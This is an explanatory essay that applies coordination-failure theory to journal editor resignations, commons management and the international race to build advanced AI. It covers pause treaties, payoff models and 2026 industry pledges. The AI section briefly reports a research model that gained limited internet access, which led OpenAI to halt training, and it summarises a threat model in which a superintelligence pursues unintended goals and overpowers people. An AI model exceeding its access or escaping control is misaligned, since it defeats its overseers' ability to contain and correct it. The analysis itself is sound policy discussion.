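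Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks problems in scientific publishing, lists 57 mass resignations since 2015. Cumming examined them all and found that the departing editors, or a society behind them, had launched or planned a successor journal in 25 cases. The owner gave way after the resignations in only three cases, all over individual papers. But a list of resignations omits threats that worked. In 2018 Wiley tried to appoint new chief editors at the *European Law Journal* without consulting its board, and backed down after protests, before anyone had resigned.

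Cumming also models resignation as a game with two equilibria, like the one above. In one, enough of the board leaves to found a successor. In the other, a few unhappy members leave one by one and nothing replaces the journal. If a learned society or non-profit publisher promises to support the new journal no matter how few members leave, each member can decide without guessing what the others will do. Successors followed in six of seven disputes at publisher-owned journals with ties to a society, and in 17 of 38 where no society was involved. The comparison is suggestive at best, because two of the six successors were still only plans.

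The best precedent is in economics, where the European Economic Association left Elsevier's *European Economic Review* in 2003 and started its own journal. By 2010 the new journal ranked a grade above the old one on a British list. Game theorists may now do the same. In July 2026 Elsevier declined to renew the contract of the chief editor of *Games and Economic Behavior*. The other editors and 58 of the journal's 62 advisory editors resigned, and the Game Theory Society is considering starting its own journal.

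### Changing one part from inside or outside

*eLife*, an independent biology journal, acted alone in 2023 when it began publishing every paper it sent for peer review, along with the reviewers' comments. Some of its editors resigned that year, which Retraction Watch attributes to the new model and the firing of the editor-in-chief. Clarivate, the company that issues impact factors, later reduced its indexing of the journal from full to partial, so *eLife* lost its impact factor. Authors whose hiring committees count impact factors now have a reason to publish elsewhere, as Cecie would have predicted.

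It is less clear what a journal loses by becoming free to read. *What happens when a journal converts to Open Access* (2021) describes two journals whose impact factors stayed flat or fell after they switched to open access. But both had also changed publisher and were accepting about 50% more submissions, so the switch may not have been the cause.

Research funders can make thousands of researchers change at once, much as the federal government did with hospitals and central-line infections. Plan S, announced in 2018 by a group of mainly European funders, requires the researchers they fund to make their papers free to read as soon as they are published. Since July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has required its researchers to put accepted manuscripts in a free archive upon publication.

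A researcher can obey such a rule without waiting for colleagues. But they can also keep publishing in the same prestigious journal, so the rules improve access without weakening the owner's position. When a journal becomes fully open access, its owner can charge authors instead of readers. *NeuroImage*'s editors left over such a fee, and in 2026 editors of *Statistics and Computing* resigned when Springer Nature introduced a charge of $2,990 per paper. Open-access policies and fees are the most common main cause of the resignations Cumming studied, accounting for 14 of the 57.

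### Do people coordinate more often than the book implies?

One reader of Yudkowsky's chapter objected that Cecie could not explain the replication movement, in which scientists organised against poor research standards before a major funder helped them. In 2011 the psychologist Brian Nosek began recruiting volunteers to repeat published experiments. About 270 researchers eventually repeated 100 of them, and only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. The reader thought these scientists acted because they believed in testing claims and were willing to follow good leaders, whatever their incentives.

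This is a fair criticism of Cecie, who explains nearly everything by incentives. But each repeated experiment was useful by itself, so the volunteers did not have to reach a threshold before their work was worth doing. In that respect they were more like Gura's team than like the editors of *Lingua*. Cecie also concedes that science can make gradual progress on replication.

The work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, is a stronger challenge. *Ostrom's central idea* (2012) summarises her research on how communities manage shared forests, fisheries, pastures and water. Martin Sustrik compares her with Yudkowsky in *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons*. He thinks Yudkowsky explains bad equilibria very well but offers no way out of them, whereas Ostrom offers several.

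One example is the groundwater under Los Angeles. Every user gained by pumping more, and the law made this worse by basing water rights on past use. In the Raymond Basin, where users were taking 38% more than the rain replaced, the city of Pasadena sued the others. Nobody could predict who would lose most from a ruling, so they all had a reason to negotiate. Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut back in proportion. In the nearby West Basin, which had almost 500 parties, the process took 16 years and cost about $3 million. A similar attempt in San Bernardino County failed. Sustrik suspects it failed because officials imposed the plan without giving the users a forum to discuss it.

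These groups had a harder problem than researchers do, one closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a water user can still gain by cheating after everyone has agreed to pump less. But Pasadena could use a lawsuit to force the others to negotiate, and no editor can do that to a publisher.

Sustrik lists eight features Ostrom found in arrangements that had lasted for centuries, and academic fields have some of them. Monitoring is easy because anyone can see where a colleague publishes. Linguists imposed a mild penalty when they refused to review for *Lingua*. Many fields have learned societies where members can argue about what to do, and each field can choose a kind of journal that suits it.

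But Ostrom's communities had clear boundaries, whereas a journal can recruit authors from anywhere, as *NeuroImage* did. The people who made the communities' rules also had to follow them, and outsiders did not interfere. At a commercial journal, the owner sets the fees, appoints the editor and keeps the title if the board objects. A field can avoid this by founding a journal that a society owns, but that does not prevent every dispute, since eight of the 57 mass resignations were at journals that already belonged to a society.

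## The race to build advanced AI: whether one developer or one country can stop

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that AI researchers often told him they were worried about safety but did not dare to say so aloud. By his account, public silence on the subject had ended only three years earlier. A careful essay by the physicist Stephen Hawking did not end it, because his sober tone made readers think it was easy to blunder on the topic. The silence ended after Elon Musk tweeted about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and said offhand that building a superintelligent machine was "summoning the demon". Journalists prepared to report a gaffe but found that the public did not see one.

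Yudkowsky explains both cases the same way he explains the investors who fund only red-haired founders, which is that people act on what they expect others to believe. He thinks American politicians avoided endorsing gay marriage for years because journalists would have called it a blunder, and that coverage would have made it one. Private support meanwhile grew slowly. Once a few politicians had endorsed it without harm, journalists changed their expectations, more politicians spoke, and the taboo collapsed much faster than private opinion had changed.

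Suppose 60 of 100 researchers are worried about AI, and each will speak only if at least 30 others seem to agree. Nobody is speaking, so each guesses that about ten others agree. All 60 stay silent, so their guesses stay at about ten. An anonymous survey could end this silence without changing anyone's incentives or opinion of AI.

Much of the silence has since ended. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Yet the companies kept building. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, points out that many of the people now pressing ahead had signed a 2023 letter calling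 for a pause. The race therefore can't be continuing only because people are mistaken about what others believe.

### What each participant loses by stopping alone

A developer that stops loses customers and staff to its rivals and disappoints its shareholders. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI has postponed its own. An investor who withdraws gives up a share of the profits, and somebody else supplies the money. A government that holds its companies back may fall behind another country in military power. Each of them can argue, with some justification, that AI development would continue without them.

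Chip suppliers are harder to replace. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the institute where Yudkowsky works, notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML builds. If ASML or TSMC stopped, developers everywhere would soon run short of new chips, although they could keep using their old ones. A single supplier could therefore slow the whole race, but it would lose most of its income. A government could change that supplier's incentives, much as federal payments changed hospitals' incentives to prevent infections.

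Academic researchers rarely use Yudkowsky's vocabulary, but they have reached similar conclusions by another route. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that would each lose by changing strategy alone, though both would gain by changing together, which is nearly the definition of an inferior equilibrium. The three researchers, who work at the RAND Corporation, build instead on Thomas Schelling and other theorists of the nuclear arms race.

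### The case for an international halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody could safely win the race. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers that they cannot interpret, so they cannot choose the goals it ends up with. They expect that a system far more capable than people would almost certainly pursue goals other than the ones its developers intended, would need the resources people live on, and would defeat people as reliably as a chess program beats them at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop large-scale work on general AI, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Reviewers were divided. Adam Becker wrote in *The Atlantic* that the book makes no evidence-based scientific case.

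If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it, as they are certain it would, a government gains nothing by building it first and should stop even if others continue. The race is a coordination problem only among people who think winning might go well. MIRI's case for a treaty depends on the fact that many governments do think so, or at least want the benefits of the advances that lead to superintelligence.

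*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that the institute's technical governance team published in November 2025. It would begin with the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as many. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval from both countries' inspectors. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, together worth roughly $500,000, would have to move them to a monitored site. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, since better methods let people build the same system with fewer chips. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, in an emergency, with cyberattacks or military strikes.

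This would change the situation for developers, chip makers, researchers and two governments at the same time. It would not need every country to join. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter or detect a project elsewhere.

Proposals differ on whether the two governments should move toward limits gradually. MIRI sketches a path in which they first open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, then test methods of verification together, and only later accept limits. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking smaller steps first, because they think the situation is already out of hand. The infant nutrition case is a reason to take the gradual path seriously, since each permit for Omegaven made the next step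 easier. The comparison is limited, though, because the disease was not getting worse during the sixteen years Gura's team took.

### A game with two answers

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives one country's payoff, and the other country faces the same table.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | *T* | 1 |

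*T* is the value of racing while the other side holds back. It includes the power a winner would gain and the risk that the winner loses control of the AI it has built.

If *T* = 2, neither country has a reason to break a mutual pause, because racing would lower its payoff from 3 to 2. Mutual racing is also stable, since a country that stopped alone would drop from 1 to 0. If the chance that the other country stops is *p*, stopping has an average payoff of 3*p* and racing has an average payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so a country should stop only if *p* is above 50%.

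If *T* = 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than the 3*p* from restraint however much the countries trust each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a pause needs verification and a penalty for cheating. If every cheat is caught and penalized, a penalty above 1 makes cheating on a restrained partner worth less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the penalty has to be above 2.

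Trust matters even when racing carries a penalty. If a country that races while the other restrains itself faces an expected penalty of *k*, restraint is the better choice when *p*, the probability that the other country restrains itself, is above 1/*k*. When *k* is barely above 1, a country must be nearly certain of the other's restraint, while a *k* of 2 lowers the threshold to 50%.

### Which game the real race is

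Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that *T* is low, using their opponents' own premises. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that saw itself losing might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. They conclude that a rational state that cares most about survival should prefer a mutual pause to winning.

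In their illustrative numbers, a side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. By the calculation above, a side then needs only 11% confidence that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice, so they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. They expect satellites to spot the enormous data centres such a project needs, though they concede that this gets harder if developers learn to train across many small sites or with much less computing power. An inspector who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see military secrets.

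The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, holds the opposite view, that democracies have to win. So does Hunter Ash, who is quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) as saying that there is "no pause button". The post, on the forum LessWrong, replies with a formula. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm of a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the winner's AI turns out to be uncontrollable. Building while the other side holds back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and if neither builds, the payoff is 0. The race therefore stops being a prisoner's dilemma once

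*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe cancels out the expected benefit of winning. If the two are equally large, the risk has to be 50%. A commenter objected that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning so highly that they would need to see a much greater risk before it cancelled out the benefit.

The harm of losing to the other side does not appear in the formula, so fear of losing can't by itself turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does affect how much the countries must trust each other to pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9, *q* is 20%, and each side wins half the time if both race. If losing is worth −1, a country should hold back when it is more than 44% confident that the other will too. If losing is worth −10, it needs to be more than 81% confident. So two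 people can agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about a pause because one of them is more afraid of losing to China.

Abraham and colleagues take no side. In their model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if a country's expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds the harm acceleration does to everyone. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating raises the chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, the expected gain is 2. Any shared harm above 2 then makes a mutual pause stable. Nobody can measure that harm in advance, so the outcome depends on what the two governments believe about it and whether each knows what the other believes.

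### What a leader can do alone

Roussel and colleagues add the possibility that one country is ahead. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that "pauses" has no such risk, and it can still come first because it keeps developing AI, only more slowly. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

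In one case, the winner gets everything and both countries have a fairly good idea of how hard superintelligence is to build. If neither country is ahead, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the rival keeps racing makes sense only once a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. Between these figures, each country would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too.

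If one country has a lead big enough to win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it should pause even against a racing rival once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The rival will keep racing until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Pausing alone lowers the leader's chance of winning to about 62%, but it also lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because only the rival can now cause one. Under these assumptions the system is not broken in multiple places, since the leader can make the result much better alone. With no lead, the same pause would lower the risk only to about 12%.

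These results depend on treating a pause as slow, careful progress. A leader that stopped completely would eventually lose the race to its rival. The 15% is also a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. Still, the model gives a reason to distinguish between stopping and being careful, and other writers recommend careful measures that no rival has to match. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, want the United States to improve safety by itself and with others. They think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, in which case an American sprint could provoke it to start. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would leave the pace of AI alone and make the country better able to withstand the shocks.

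### Pauses, pledges and talks in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had promised since 2023 that the company would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The change also suits Anthropic's business, which gives the company a motive to offer this reason, but it is the reason the two-player game would predict.

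Seven months later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). This looks like the way the silence ended in 2014, when one prominent person spoke and others found it safe to agree. The statements gave each developer better information about the others but did not commit any of them to slowing down. Huamani and Chan note that any leading company could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but that the proposals depend on joint action and some regulation.

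OpenAI has briefly paused training on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules" (August 2026). It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Those eleven days were too short to show what a developer would lose by pausing for longer. OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes probably made OpenAI's training safer without anyone else's cooperation, but they don't bind other developers.

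The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, involves more parts of the system, including competing developers and the main chip designer, Nvidia. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Each company can accept the cost of an audit knowing that the others have agreed to one too, but the commitments are voluntary.

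Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Shared warnings are useful even among a few companies, but a limit on the pace of development would not be useful without the United States and China, the two leading countries.

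Yudkowsky and Soares have tried an assurance contract, using their book's website to collect pledges to march in Washington if 100,000 people pledge to do the same. The contract commits only the marchers, who would still have to persuade the US government, which has to deal with China.

In September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios wrote in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). Both resemble the early steps on MIRI's path. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI,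 but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could manage without trust if they agreed on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal. That threat would be the kind of penalty required in the *T* = 4 game. Talks without a penalty can raise each side's confidence in the other, which may be enough if *T* is 2. If *T* is 4, each country would still do better by racing, even if they trusted each other completely.
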